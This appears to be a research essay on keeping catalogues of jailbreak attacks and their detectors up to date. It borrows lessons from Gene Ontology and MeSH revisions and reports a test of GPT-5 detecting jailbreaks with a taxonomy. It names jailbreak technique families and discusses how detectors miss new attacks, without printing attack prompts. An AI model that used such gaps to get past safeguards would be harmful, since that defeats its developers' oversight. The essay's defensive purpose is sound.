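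Security researchers who have run date-ordered tests disagree on how much retraining helps. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors of malware-generated web addresses missed far more of them as the gap between training and testing grew, and that yearly retraining helped only briefly. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) also found that retrained malware classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Weekly retraining worked much better for Piet and colleagues, but their test covered only ten months.

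Performance also doesn't always fall steadily over time. *McNdroid* (2026) trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from later years. The detectors did far worse on these than on apps from the training period, but they sometimes did better on distant years than on nearer ones.

*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) found even less regularity in tools that search code for security flaws. Tang and colleagues ran seven fixed versions of three tools on 20,000 pieces of code dated from 2016 to 2025. When they compared earlier and later code from the same projects, one version of CodeQL did worse on the later code at every time gap, by up to 0.16 in average F1, while two versions of Infer did better at every gap. They conclude that no tool loses a fixed amount of F1 per year.

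Even where scores improved, the tool may not have found more flaws. All seven versions were close to random guessing at telling flawed code from repaired code, and newer versions of CodeQL scored higher mainly because they raised more alarms on both. Infer scored zero every year on most of the projects where its score held steady.

These tools follow hand-written rules and don't learn from labelled attacks, so their results may not carry over to jailbreak detectors. The results are still a reason not to schedule retraining on the assumption that a detector gets worse by a fixed percentage each year. A maintainer would do better to test the current detector on recent attacks every month or so, and to compare results on similar kinds of attack to avoid mistaking a change in the mix of attacks for a change in the detector.

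### Giving GPT-5 a taxonomy

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model detects more jailbreaks with a taxonomy in its instructions. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks of a small Italian model and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 60 (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. The taxonomy helped it catch 13 that it had missed and made it miss 2 that it had caught. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

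The test included no harmless conversations, so it can't show whether GPT-5 became better at telling jailbreaks from ordinary prompts or just flagged more prompts of every kind. A long list of tricks could lead GPT-5 to flag innocent role play or an urgent but legitimate request.

GPT-5 was also poor at naming the techniques in a conversation. When Giarrusso and colleagues tested it, GPT-5 found on average 22% of the correct top-level families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. A maintainer who used its labels to track which categories were growing would get unreliable counts.

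Giarrusso and colleagues had refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same contest that supplied the 91 test conversations, so it fitted them unusually well. The gain of 12 percentage points would probably be smaller for attacks invented later.

An old taxonomy might do no harm, since GPT-5 can still use what it knows about jailbreaks. But it could make detection worse if GPT-5 treats the list as complete and classifies any unlisted technique as harmless. The instructions in this experiment may encourage that, because they required GPT-5 to name the technique it detected or answer "benign".

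Researchers could measure the effect of an outdated taxonomy by testing the same model on attacks and harmless prompts from 2026 with a taxonomy from 2023, with a current one, and with none. If the model did worse with the 2023 taxonomy than with none, a company that couldn't keep its taxonomy up to date would be better off deleting it.

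## How revisions of the Gene Ontology change scientific results

Biologists have been measuring the effects of outdated categories for longer than jailbreak researchers have. Many of them use the Gene Ontology, a shared, controlled set of terms for what genes do, with defined relations among the terms. According to *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025), the staff of three databases, on the fruit fly, the mouse and yeast, set it up around 1998. Its public archive goes back to 2004, so a researcher can analyse the same experiment with the 2004 categories and the 2015 categories and compare the conclusions.

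### Terms, relations and annotations

Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* that the ontology had 39,906 terms in July 2025. The terms describe what a gene product, usually a protein, does at the molecular level, where in the cell it acts, and which larger process it contributes to, such as copying DNA.

Relations connect the terms. "Is a" marks a subtype, and "part of" marks a component or a step. A term can have more than one parent. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Gene Ontology overview* gives the example of "hexose biosynthetic process" (the making of a kind of sugar), which has the parents "hexose metabolic process" and "monosaccharide biosynthetic process".

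Curators link genes to the ontology's terms in records called annotations, which are separate from the ontology itself. Each annotation links one gene product to one term and records the kind of evidence, such as an experiment or a computer prediction. It also counts toward every broader term above that one. For example, a gene annotated with "protein tyrosine kinase" automatically counts as a "protein kinase" too (Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis, 2018, *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology*). If editors move a term to a new parent, the number of genes under that parent can therefore change even when the annotations stay the same.

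The categories in a catalogue of jailbreaks correspond to the Gene Ontology's terms, and the labels on individual prompts correspond to its annotations.

### How enrichment analysis works

Many experiments in genetics end with a list of genes, for example those that are unusually active in people with influenza. Enrichment analysis looks for terms that turn up in the list more often than chance would explain. A common method is the hypergeometric test, which Hale, Thapa and Ghersi (2019), in *FunSet*, write as

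P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n), summed from x = k to the smaller of K and n

N is the number of genes in the background set, K is how many of those have the term, n is the number of genes on the list, and k is how many of those have the term. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose 5 of 20 genes have the term "immune response". An experiment produces a list of 4 genes, and 3 of them have the term. Of the 4,845 possible lists of 4 genes, 150 contain exactly three immune genes and 5 contain four, so the probability of getting at least three by chance is 155/4,845, or 3.2%. By the usual 5% standard, the list is enriched for immune response.

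Now suppose curators learn that two more of the 20 genes, neither on the list, also take part in immune response. The experiment hasn't changed, but K rises from 5 to 7, the probability rises to 10.1%, and the finding is no longer significant. The same would happen if those two genes already had the term "inflammation" and editors made inflammation a subtype of immune response. If only the fourth gene on the list gained the annotation instead, the probability for the same experiment would fall to 0.3%.

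A real analysis tests thousands of terms. With 10,000 terms and a 5% standard, up to 500 could pass by chance, so researchers apply a correction. *GOATOOLS* (Klopfenstein, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes several, including one that allows up to 5% of the significant results to be false. Such corrections get stricter as the number of tests grows, so adding terms to the ontology can also change the results for existing terms.

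### How the consortium revises the ontology

The Gene Ontology Consortium maintains the vocabulary. Many requests for new terms come from curators who are annotating a paper and can't find a term that fits. Outsiders can also request terms or changes on a public GitHub tracker. The consortium's editors put the agreed changes into the ontology.

*The Gene Ontology of eukaryotic cilia and flagella* (Roncaglia, van Dam et al., 2017) describes one large revision. Cilia and flagella are hair-like structures on cells. In 2012 the ontology used the same terms for bacterial flagella and the flagella of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. It also separated eukaryotic flagella from cilia, although biologists regard them as the same structure. Specialists from outside the consortium proposed a list of changes. A working group of specialists, editors and curators debated them on the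 tracker and sought other opinions on the disputed ones. By 2017 the project had created or modified 127 terms, and curators had moved old annotations to the right term according to the type of organism.

The consortium has also begun using an AI agent to help research and write terms, and is still evaluating it. In an earlier trial, language models wrote some definitions that were plausible but subtly wrong, and Aleksander and colleagues say that only the more expert curators noticed the errors.

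New versions of the Gene Ontology come out every month. According to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Downloads overview*, the archive has versions from March 2004 onward, and since August 2018 each complete monthly release has had a permanent identifier that papers can cite.

Editors keep a retired term in the ontology and mark it as obsolete. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term* tells them to write "OBSOLETE" at the start of the term's definition, give the reason, and add the identifier of the replacement. For instance, the entry for the retired term GO:0004647 in Planteome's *Obsolete Term Information* points to GO:0036424. If no term replaces the old one exactly, editors can list possible alternatives under the tag "consider". The OBO Foundry's *Stability of Term Meaning*, a rule for biomedical ontologies, also distinguishes exact replacements from suggestions.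 The distinction matters because a program can safely follow an exact replacement, but a person has to choose among suggestions.

Updating annotations takes more work than updating the terms themselves. Before retiring a term, curators review the annotations that use it and move them to another term where they can. To retire one group of terms, for proteins that bind to modified histones (the proteins that DNA winds around), they had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* describes a project that is built on the ontology and updates automatically every month. An automatic step handles retired terms, but people have to re-examine the experimental evidence before they can apply new terms.

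Maintaining an ontology can also make it smaller. Between November 2022 and July 2025, the Gene Ontology's editors added 768 terms and retired 4,173, about a tenth of the total. Some of the retired terms duplicated other terms, and others were too specific to be useful.

### Ten years of versions

In *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (2018), Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues measured how much revisions change results. They took gene lists from 104 analyses of 92 diseases, ran enrichment analysis on each list with yearly versions of the ontology from 2004 to 2015, and compared the significant terms with those found using the March 2015 version. They scored agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of terms that two results share by the number that appear in either. The index ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical results).

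They also tested older versions of the ontology and the annotations separately. With annotations from January 2015 and the ontology from 2004, the median score was 0.27. With the ontology from January 2015 and annotations from 2010 or earlier, it was 0.04 to 0.10, so older annotations changed the results more than the older ontology did.

Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing a protein called interferon-gamma, so an analysis of influenza genes should find the term "response to interferon-gamma". It did so only with versions of the Gene Ontology from 2012 onward. The term didn't exist until March 2008, and for the next three years it covered 15 genes, only 2 of which were among the 967 on the influenza list. In 2012 the number of genes rose to 87 and the term became significant. Tomczak and colleagues attribute the increase to research that followed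 the 2009 influenza pandemic. The timing fits, but they don't trace the new annotations to particular studies.

The annotations were also spread very unevenly across genes. In 2015, 16% of human protein-coding genes had more than ten annotations each, and together they had 58% of all annotations. About a third of genes had none. These figures exclude annotations made by computer without human review. With those included, 27% of genes still had 69% of the annotations.

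Agreement with the 2015 results correlated strongly (0.984) with the share of genes that had more than ten annotations. But both rose over the same years, so the correlation is weak evidence that one caused the other.

A revision can lower agreement between results and still improve them. In the influenza example, the later result is the correct one, and Roncaglia and colleagues found that their revision improved the analysis of cilia data. Tomczak and colleagues measured whether results stayed the same, and they say they didn't test whether the different results still made sense together.

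### Old software

Researchers can get outdated results without choosing an old version of the Gene Ontology, because their software may not have been updated. According to Hale and colleagues, the main result of *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis* (Wadi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) is that outdated tools recovered only 26% of the biological processes and pathways that researchers found with more current data.

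The 26% is a share of the current findings, so it doesn't show how many of the old findings were wrong. A smaller comparison by Hale and colleagues makes the difference clear. They analysed one list of suspected cancer genes with data from 2013 and again with data from 2018. The newer data gave 630 significant terms, of which 364 were new, and 64 of the old terms had dropped out. That means 330 terms were significant in 2013 and 266 in both years. The same comparison can produce four quite different numbers:

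| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 2018 findings already present in 2013 | 266 / 630 | 42% |
| Share of 2013 findings still present in 2018 | 266 / 330 | 81% |
| Jaccard index | 266 / 694 | 0.38 |
| Dice index | 2 × 266 / (330 + 630) | 0.55 |

Someone who used the 2013 data would have missed more than half of the later findings, but most of what they did report would have held up.

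### A study that found stable results

Groß, Hartung and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of ontology evolution on functional analyses*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They reanalysed two lists of genes that natural selection appears to have favoured, one from primates and one from rodents, using yearly versions of the Gene Ontology from 2003 to 2010. They compared the results using the Dice index, which also runs from 0 to 1, with 2007 as the reference year.

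They then scored the results in a more lenient way. They grouped significant terms that were directly connected in the ontology, and counted a group as stable if it shared at least one term with a group from the other year. These are the scores for 2007 against 2010:

| Gene list | Exact terms | Groups of related terms | Exact terms, only ontology changed | Exact terms, only annotations changed |
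|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primates | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Rodents | 0.52 | 0.875 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Groß and colleagues conclude that results are fairly robust, because when a term drops out, a closely related one often remains. A biologist who reads "response to stress" instead of "response to stimulus" may well draw the same conclusion.

However, the lenient score can miss large losses. The rodent list had 23 significant terms in 2007 and only 8 in 2010. Its largest group shrank from 19 terms to 6 and split in two, yet it counted as fully stable. Grouping also helped less in 50 simulated datasets, where it raised the average score from 0.52–0.63 to 0.71–0.72. In the simulations, many of the terms that gained or lost significance had been close to the cutoff, so part of the instability comes from counting 4.9% as significant and 5.1% as not significant.

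### Why the studies disagree

Tomczak and colleagues think the length of time between versions is one of the main reasons. Groß and colleagues compared each version with a reference year in the middle of their period, so no version was more than four years away from it. Tomczak and colleagues compared versions up to 11 years apart, so small yearly changes could add up.

The formulas also differ, but this matters less. A Dice score of D corresponds to a Jaccard score of D / (2 − D), so the exact-term scores of 0.81 and 0.52 become 0.68 and 0.35. The primate results are still the more stable of the two.

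Growth in the number of significant terms has a larger effect. The influenza list had 4 significant terms in 2004 and 112 in 2015. Even if all four had still been significant in 2015, the Jaccard index would have been at most 4/112, or 0.04. Counting related terms as matches would not have fixed the low overlap, because none of the four concerned the immune system or the response to a stimulus.

The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The exact list of significant terms can change a lot in three years, but the broad subjects mostly stay the same. Over a decade, whole subjects can appear that the older data were too sparse to show.

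The much larger study by Jacobson and colleagues supports this reading. For 2,573 published gene lists, they compared the results from around the time of publication with those from January 2018. They called a list stable if its two results were more alike than 95% of comparisons between unrelated lists. Overall, 53% were stable, but the share fell from 71% of lists up to 10 years old to 55% of those aged 10 to 12 years and 38% of older ones.

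That is a weak test, since a result can resemble its older version more than it resembles an unrelated experiment and still support a different conclusion. Some lists passed with Jaccard scores of about 0.01. The average number of significant terms had also risen from 21 to 110, which lowered the scores. Because 90% of the lists were more than nine years old, the study shows little about changes over two or three years, the period that matters most for jailbreaks.

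### What attack catalogues can borrow

The easiest habit to copy is citing the version. Aleksander and colleagues ask authors to name the release in any published analysis. Tomczak and colleagues also want the versions of the ontology and the annotations, and the gene list in a form that lets others rerun the analysis. Researchers testing jailbreaks could likewise give the versions of the taxonomy and the labelled prompts, and keep the prompts and replies so that somebody can sort them again later. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Best Practices* tells outside projects to use the latest version, which is good advice for a new analysis, but anyone checking an old one needs the archived version.

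Maintainers should also measure changes in categories separately from changes in labels. Suppose a catalogue has 100 prompts, with 40 labeled "role play" and 15 labeled "fictional scenario". Its editors make fictional scenario a subtype of role play, and annotators recheck the other 45 prompts, labeling 10 as role play and 5 as fictional scenario. The new categories alone would raise the role play count from 40 to 55, and the new labels alone would raise it to 50. Together they raise it to 70, because the 5 prompts newly labeled as fictional scenario count as role play only if both changes are made.

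A maintainer would need to run all four combinations of old and new ontology and annotations to see this. The effects of changing the ontology and changing the annotations can also partly cancel. For the primate genes, changing only the ontology gave a score of 0.70, but changing the annotations as well brought it back up to 0.81.

Attention to attacks is likely to be as uneven as attention to genes. The papers that Iyer and colleagues collected mention a few attacks, such as GCG, far more often than most others. A category for a newly discovered attack could stay nearly empty for years, as the interferon-gamma term did, and a test with five prompts in that category could easily miss a serious weakness. Publishing the number of labelled examples in each category would let readers tell a tested category from one with few or no examples. Tomczak and colleagues recommend reporting how many genes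 an analysis left out for lack of annotations, and a jailbreak report could likewise give the number of attacks it left out because nobody had labelled them.

Adding a category also means checking old examples against it. If annotators apply the new label only to new prompts, a technique that attackers have used for years will seem to have first appeared when the category was added.

### Where the comparison fails

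*Measuring the Evolution of Ontology Complexity* lists five reasons that earlier researchers found for revising the Gene Ontology: errors, a wider scope, groups of users who use words differently, new discoveries, and new kinds of relation between terms. All five are changes in what people know or how they describe it, since genes don't change their behaviour to avoid fitting a category.

Some genes are part of an arms race, because microbes evolve ways around the immune system, and the ontology has terms for how they disrupt their hosts. But microbes evolve in response to their hosts, so the consortium's choice of terms doesn't affect them, whereas a published catalogue of jailbreaks can change what both attackers and developers do next.

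Better annotations can bring the analysis of a 2004 influenza sample closer to the truth, because the biology in the sample hasn't changed. Sorting the jailbreaks of 2023 into the categories of 2026 can also improve the record of what attackers tried in 2023, but it can't show whether those attacks work on a current model.

Gaps in gene research also have different consequences from gaps in jailbreak testing. A gene's function stays the same whether or not anyone has studied it, but attackers have a reason to use an attack more when nobody tests for it, particularly if developers are blocking the well-known alternatives.

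The consortium's pace would also be too slow for a jailbreak taxonomy. Aleksander and colleagues describe the ontology as reasonably complete in most areas of biology, and the editors now spend more of their time simplifying it. Biologists could wait four years for the interferon-gamma term to become useful because the immune response to influenza did not change in that time. If a jailbreak category took that long to collect enough examples, developers would have replaced the models those attacks were written for several times by then.

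## How MeSH is revised each year

The US National Library of Medicine updates most of its vocabulary, Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), only once a year, whereas the Gene Ontology comes out in a new version every month. The Library uses MeSH to label articles in MEDLINE, the indexed part of the PubMed database, so that people can find articles on a subject even when authors use different words for it.

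### Headings, synonyms and trees

A heading is the official name for a subject, such as "Migraine Disorders". Most headings have synonyms, which the Library calls entry terms, and a search for a synonym leads to the heading. The Library arranges headings in trees from broad to narrow, and one heading can appear in several trees. A PubMed search for a heading automatically includes the narrower headings below it.

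The National Library of Medicine's *MeSH Record Types* also lists 78 qualifiers, which limit a heading to one aspect. For example, "Liver/drug effects" marks an article about what drugs do to the liver. Publication types are labels for the kind of article, such as a clinical trial.

The 2026 edition has 31,110 headings, according to a dataset from Cultural Cartography. The Library added 160 headings for that edition, about 0.5% of the total, and changed 42 (*NLM Classification 2026 Winter Edition Now Available*, NLM Technical Bulletin, 2026). The bulletin lists 11 of the 42 changes, and six of those only reorder the words, such as "Pain, Postoperative" becoming "Postoperative Pain".

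### From a suggestion to a new edition

Anyone can suggest a change through an online form. In 2022 the National Library of Medicine was receiving about 700 suggestions a year, according to the slides for its *NLM Office Hours, MeSH Listening Session* (2022). A staff member drafts a recommendation on each one, and the MeSH team decides by consensus at one of seven meetings a year.

The team first checks whether existing headings identify the literature on the subject. It also looks for enough published articles to justify a heading, a test librarians call literary warrant. The National Library of Medicine's *Introduction to MeSH* warns against both too much change and too little. The team usually names a heading with the term most common among authors writing in English. It generally rejects short acronyms because the same letters can stand for several things.

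A new edition normally comes out in late November. According to the National Library of Medicine's *User Suggestions for Medical Subject Headings*, a change that misses it may appear the following year. A suggestion made in October could therefore take more than a year to have an effect. For the 2025 edition, the Library planned to switch its online browser to the new headings on December 5, 2024, and to finish updating old article records by mid-January.

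The 2026 edition was late. In December 2025, the NLM Technical Bulletin's *MeSH and PubMed Baseline Release Scheduled for January 2026* (2025) announced that the Library had postponed its update of old records to an unspecified date in early 2026. The Library had finished the update by January 30, when the NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026) reported that the indexing software would keep assigning some 2025 terms for two to three months while staff retrained it. An article indexed in March could still have carried a 2025 heading. The Library planned to correct those records afterwards.

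### What happens to articles already indexed

The effect on old records depends on the kind of change. The National Library of Medicine describes these effects most fully on an older page, archived in 2008, and its recent pages describe the same treatment of renamed and new headings.

| Change | Example | Articles already indexed | Searches for the old term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename | Influenzavirus C became Gammainfluenzavirus (2024) | Get the new name | Lead to the new heading |
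| Merge | Five kinds of review became Review (2004 and 2005) | Count as Review | Lead to Review |
| Split | Seals became three headings (2005) | Staff sort them among the three | No longer lead to any heading |
| Retirement | Portrait, a publication type (2025) | Keep the old label | Still work |
| New heading | Cardio-Oncology (2024) | Stay as they were | Not applicable |

Splitting a heading takes the most work. In 2005 the Library first replaced every "Seals" with "Seals, Earless", then looked for the articles that belonged under "Fur Seals" or "Sea Lions" instead. If the maintainer of a jailbreak catalogue split a role play category this way and stopped after the first step, all the old examples would end up in a single new category.

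Retired labels can also mislead anyone who counts articles by year. The Library stopped applying 11 publication types in 2025, including "Portrait", so the number of new records with that label drops to zero even if journals still print portraits.

Moving a heading within a tree changes search results without changing the label on any article. In 2024 the National Library of Medicine moved yellow fever, dengue and Zika from "Arbovirus Infections" to a new heading, "Mosquito-Borne Diseases". Anyone with a saved search for "Arbovirus Infections" had to add the new heading to keep the same coverage. In a class on such changes early that year, Library staff said that tick-borne encephalitis had dropped out of a related search. A participant pointed out that it still seemed to be there, in another branch, and the staff agreed that they might have missed it.

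### Cardio-Oncology before and after 2024

Cardio-oncology, which deals with heart disease in people who have cancer, got its own heading in the 2024 edition. When the staff searched for that heading in class, a few weeks after the edition came into use, they found six articles. The number was bound to grow as new articles were indexed, but the Library doesn't usually add a new heading to articles it has already indexed.

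The record for "Cardio-Oncology" has a "previous indexing" note, which lists "Medical Oncology" for 2010 to 2023. To cover the whole period, the staff searched for all articles under "Cardio-Oncology", along with those the Library had indexed under "Medical Oncology" in those years. The "Medical Oncology" results include many cancer articles unrelated to the heart, so the searcher has to add other terms or sort through them by hand.

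Some new headings lack such a note. For "Emergency Room Visits", which had 31 articles, the staff suggested trying the next broader headings. One of them, "Emergency Medical Services", returned more than 170,000 articles.

In October 2005, shortly before "Abdominal Fat" became a heading, a PubMed search for that phrase found 5,573 articles that already had MeSH headings. None of them would get the new heading, so a search restricted to it would have missed them all, though some may have mentioned abdominal fat only in passing.

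The Library makes exceptions and relabels some older articles. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *Annual MeSH Processing for 2025* (2024), it applied the new publication type "Scoping Review" to articles going back to 2020, and "Network Meta-Analysis" to articles going back to 2017. Relabelling everything would be a huge job for a database that gained 1.4 million records in 2022. Most jailbreak catalogues are small enough to relabel completely with a language model, the method Damianakis and Psounis used to label their templates. A note on previous categories is a reasonable stopgap, but a maintainer with a few thousand prompts has little reason not to relabel them all.

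Catalogues should also record both when an item came out and when it was labeled, as the Library does for articles. A 1988 journal issue that the Library indexes in 2024 gets the 2024 headings. Likewise, a 2023 jailbreak labeled in 2026 gets the 2026 categories, and without both dates nobody can tell which edition the annotator used.

The Library can also delete a heading soon after adding it. It added "Dietary Patterns" in 2024 and deleted it in 2026, telling users to use "Diet" instead.

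### A holding place for new items

Supplementary records let the Library label new chemicals, treatment protocols, diseases, organisms and population groups without waiting for the next edition. Staff create them every working day. The records sit outside the trees, but each points to at least one existing heading, which the Library adds to every article that gets the record.

The coronavirus pandemic tested this arrangement. The Library added a record for the virus on January 14, 2020 (NLM Technical Bulletin, *New MeSH Supplementary Concept Record for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus, Wuhan, China*, 2020). On February 13, after the World Health Organization announced the disease's name, it added a record for the disease. This record pointed to the headings "Coronavirus Infections" and "Pneumonia, Viral", so people who searched under either one could find the new articles (NLM Technical Bulletin,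 *New MeSH Supplementary Concept Record for Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, 2020). Five more records followed in March, including one for vaccines. In the 2021 edition, the Library promoted several coronavirus records to headings (NLM Technical Bulletin, *COVID-19 and SARS-CoV-2 MeSH Terms*, 2020).

A catalogue of jailbreaks could handle new attacks in the same way. Suppose that in March a tester finds a new way of altering images. The maintainer could immediately create a provisional record with an identifier, the date, an example, any other names for the attack, and the existing category it seems closest to. Results for that category would then include the attack, and the maintainer could decide at the next edition whether it deserved its own category. If it did, the maintainer could convert the provisional label on every example to the new category.

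This would have helped with the broad categories that Iyer and colleagues found, which took in new techniques while the list of categories stayed the same. Dated provisional records for the 40 new ways of altering images would have been hard to miss. If a new attack resembled nothing in the taxonomy, the maintainer could leave the field for the closest category blank, and the number of blanks would show how much the taxonomy lacked.

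In 2022 MeSH had 318,184 supplementary records, more than ten times its number of headings, and some have been supplementary for decades. That does little harm with chemicals, but testers would find it hard to use a long list of unreviewed attacks. The maintainer of a jailbreak taxonomy could set a date for reviewing each record, and would need a different test for promotion. The Library looks mainly for a large body of literature, but an attack that appears in one paper and works on most current models deserves attention sooner than a famous one that no longer works.

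### How well software applies the headings

A new heading is useful only if articles about the subject receive it. The Library began using software to suggest headings in 2002, and since 2024 a neural network has assigned them, with people reviewing about a third of the records. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 64 publications on this software. The software's reported F-score rose from 0.38 in 2007 to 0.74 in 2024, though the figures come from different evaluations. In one test, the current version still wrongly gave 135 of 1,705 records (8%) the heading for apples, because the articles used the word figuratively or as part of a name.

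*Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) found that the previous version assigned a heading that was too broad in 9.6% of records, even though more precise headings existed. Somebody looking for articles on visually impaired people might have to search under "Eye Diseases" as well. New headings can also be assigned to the wrong articles. *Overdiagnosis* means a correct diagnosis that doesn't help the patient, but *Trends in use of the new MeSH term “overdiagnosis”* (2025) found that some articles under that heading were about wrong diagnoses or unnecessary treatment.

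People who review medical evidence often use a filter that removes any article labelled "Animals" but not "Humans". In *Filtering failure*, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025) ran a standard search for randomized trials published in 2021 and 2022 and read the articles that the filter removed. They compared articles indexed by software, by software with human corrections, and by people. The filter had wrongly removed studies of humans from all three groups, and automated indexing increased the risk of this error.

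*Still a filtering failure?* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2026) repeated the test with articles indexed by the neural network. Only 1.1% of the articles the filter removed were studies of humans, a lower share than for either the old software or the human indexers. Because this is a share of the removed articles, it doesn't show what proportion of all human studies a reviewer would lose. The improvement applies only to newer records. The Library rarely re-indexes old ones, so a search that spans several years is probably still affected by the earlier software's mistakes.

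These studies show that search results can change when the software changes, even if the headings stay the same. A jailbreak catalogue that uses a language model to assign labels should therefore record which model assigned each one. None of the studies compares the same search before and after a yearly edition of MeSH, the kind of comparison Tomczak and colleagues made between versions of the Gene Ontology.

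### Yearly editions and the pace of jailbreaks

A yearly schedule lets users deal with all the changes at once. Every winter, a librarian can check saved searches against the Library's lists of additions, merges, splits and deletions, and compare the old and new editions in the browser. If a catalogue of jailbreaks were revised once a year, a company that tested one model in March and another in October could report both results in the same categories.

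Revising the categories only once a year causes delays. If new attacks appear at a steady rate, the average attack waits six months for the next edition, plus any time for review. But Iyer and colleagues found no attack that needed a new category, although they used a taxonomy designed with hindsight. Waiting therefore seems to harm the collection of examples more than the list of categories.

Detectors need those examples more than once a year, since Sangfor's was already missing new threats within three months. The maintainer of a jailbreak taxonomy could use two schedules, as the Library does, adding provisional records and examples as they arrive but changing the categories once a year. The Library also occasionally changes a heading between editions when necessary. A maintainer could set a threshold for such changes, such as more than 5% of a month's attacks fitting no category.

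How often the categories need revising also depends on the dividing principle. A yearly edition may be enough for a taxonomy based on how prompts are constructed, but it is too slow for one based on delivery channels, because attackers will start using new channels before the next edition comes out in November.

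## Revising categories while keeping results comparable

Revising a catalogue can change its published scores even if the prompts, the models' replies and the verdicts on them all stay the same. Suppose a test has two categories of jailbreak. The first has 200 prompts, and 20 of them succeed against a model (10%). The second also has a success rate of 10%, so the average over categories is 10%. The maintainers then split the first category into two, one of 160 prompts with 4 successes (2.5%) and one of 40 prompts with 16 successes (40%). The average over the three categories is now (2.5 + 40 + 10) / 3 = 17.5%.

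The average rose because each category counts equally, whatever its size. Before the split, the category of 200 prompts counted for half of the average, so each of its prompts had a weight of 1/400. After the split, the group of 40 counted for a third, so each of its prompts had a weight of 1/120, more than three times as much. Splitting off prompts that never work would have lowered the average instead.

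The split is still worth making, because the old 10% hid a kind of attack that succeeds 40% of the time. To keep the average comparable, the maintainers can divide the old category's weight in proportion to the number of prompts in each new group. The group of 160 gets 40% of the total weight, the group of 40 gets 10%, and the untouched category keeps its 50%, which brings the average back to 10%. Dividing the old weight equally between the two new groups would give 15.6%.

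### Rules from medical vocabularies

Hospitals that store diagnoses as codes have a similar problem, because people still need to interpret old records after the list of codes changes. Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) gives twelve requirements for such a list, several of them about revision. These requirements are still in use, and SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, a training guide based on the January 2026 rules for the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT, explains how SNOMED CT meets them.

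A concept's meaning must never change. Maintainers may improve its name or mark it as inactive, but an old record must still mean what it meant when it was written. In a medical vocabulary, for example, they can rename "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker" when they add "percutaneous pacemaker" as a separate term. They can't rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C", because a patient diagnosed with non-A-non-B hepatitis in 1980 may not have had hepatitis C. Similarly, the maintainer of a jailbreak catalogue could rename "role play" as "persona" if the definition stayed the same, but couldn't rename "foreign language" as "rare language" if some of the old prompts were in French.

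Cimino also wants identifiers that carry no meaning. If the subcategories of 1000 are numbered 1100, 1200 and so on, a maintainer can't move a category without changing its number, and a category with two parents would need two numbers. According to *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*, each concept in ICD-11, the latest edition of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, has an identifier that will never change.

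A vocabulary should also have no category called "not elsewhere classified". Such a category covers whatever the others leave out, so its meaning changes whenever maintainers add a term. If a catalogue has 30 prompts under "other" and its maintainers move 20 of them to a new category, the drop to 10 is not evidence of a change in what attackers are doing.

Maple and colleagues also rule out catch-all categories, but a maintainer still needs somewhere to put an attack that fits no existing category. A provisional record like those in MeSH avoids the problem with an "other" category because it describes a single attack.

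Revision can also leave a vocabulary with two ways to express the same thing. In Cimino's example, a doctor records "pneumonia" with the modifier "left lower lobe", and years later the vocabulary gains the single term "left lower lobe pneumonia". A search for the new term misses the old record unless the software treats the two as equivalent. A catalogue would have the same problem if prompts had been labelled with both "role play" and "cipher" and it then added a category for role play in cipher. Its maintainer would have to record that the new label is equivalent to the old pair.

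Cimino asks maintainers to publish what they changed and why. Good reasons for a change include refining a term, removing an ambiguity and retiring something obsolete. Changes to avoid include reusing an old code for a new concept, which may be the most harmful because a program that reads old and new records together would treat the two concepts as one.

### What each change does to old labels

In *Ontology Evolution: Not the Same as Schema Evolution* (2004), Natalya Noy and Michel Klein sort changes to an ontology by their effect on data already filed under it. Some changes lose no information, some lose none if someone converts the data, and some may lose information permanently. Deleting a jailbreak category along with its labels would be a permanent loss. Maintainers can avoid this by deprecating the category instead, as the Gene Ontology's editors do with obsolete terms.

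| Change | Effect on old labels | What the maintainer should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Still correct, but some old prompts may also fit the new category | The date, and whether anyone checked the old prompts |
| Rename | Still correct if the definition is the same | The old name, as a synonym |
| Split | Too broad, so somebody has to sort each prompt again | Results for each new category and for all of them together |
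| Merge | A program can convert them | The old label, as a finer detail |
| Move | Unchanged, but the totals for both parent categories change | Totals under the old and new arrangements |
| Deprecate | Still readable, but no new prompts get the label | The date, the reason and any replacement |

It is easier to list changes during a revision than to reconstruct them later. A program that simply compares two versions will show a split as one category removed and two unrelated ones added. *GOMMA* (Kirsten, Gross and colleagues, 2011) describes software that matches the categories of both versions and then applies rules to recognise splits, merges and moves. In one branch of the Gene Ontology, the software found 262 moves, 72 merges and 39 additions of whole groups of terms between September 2009 and March 2011.

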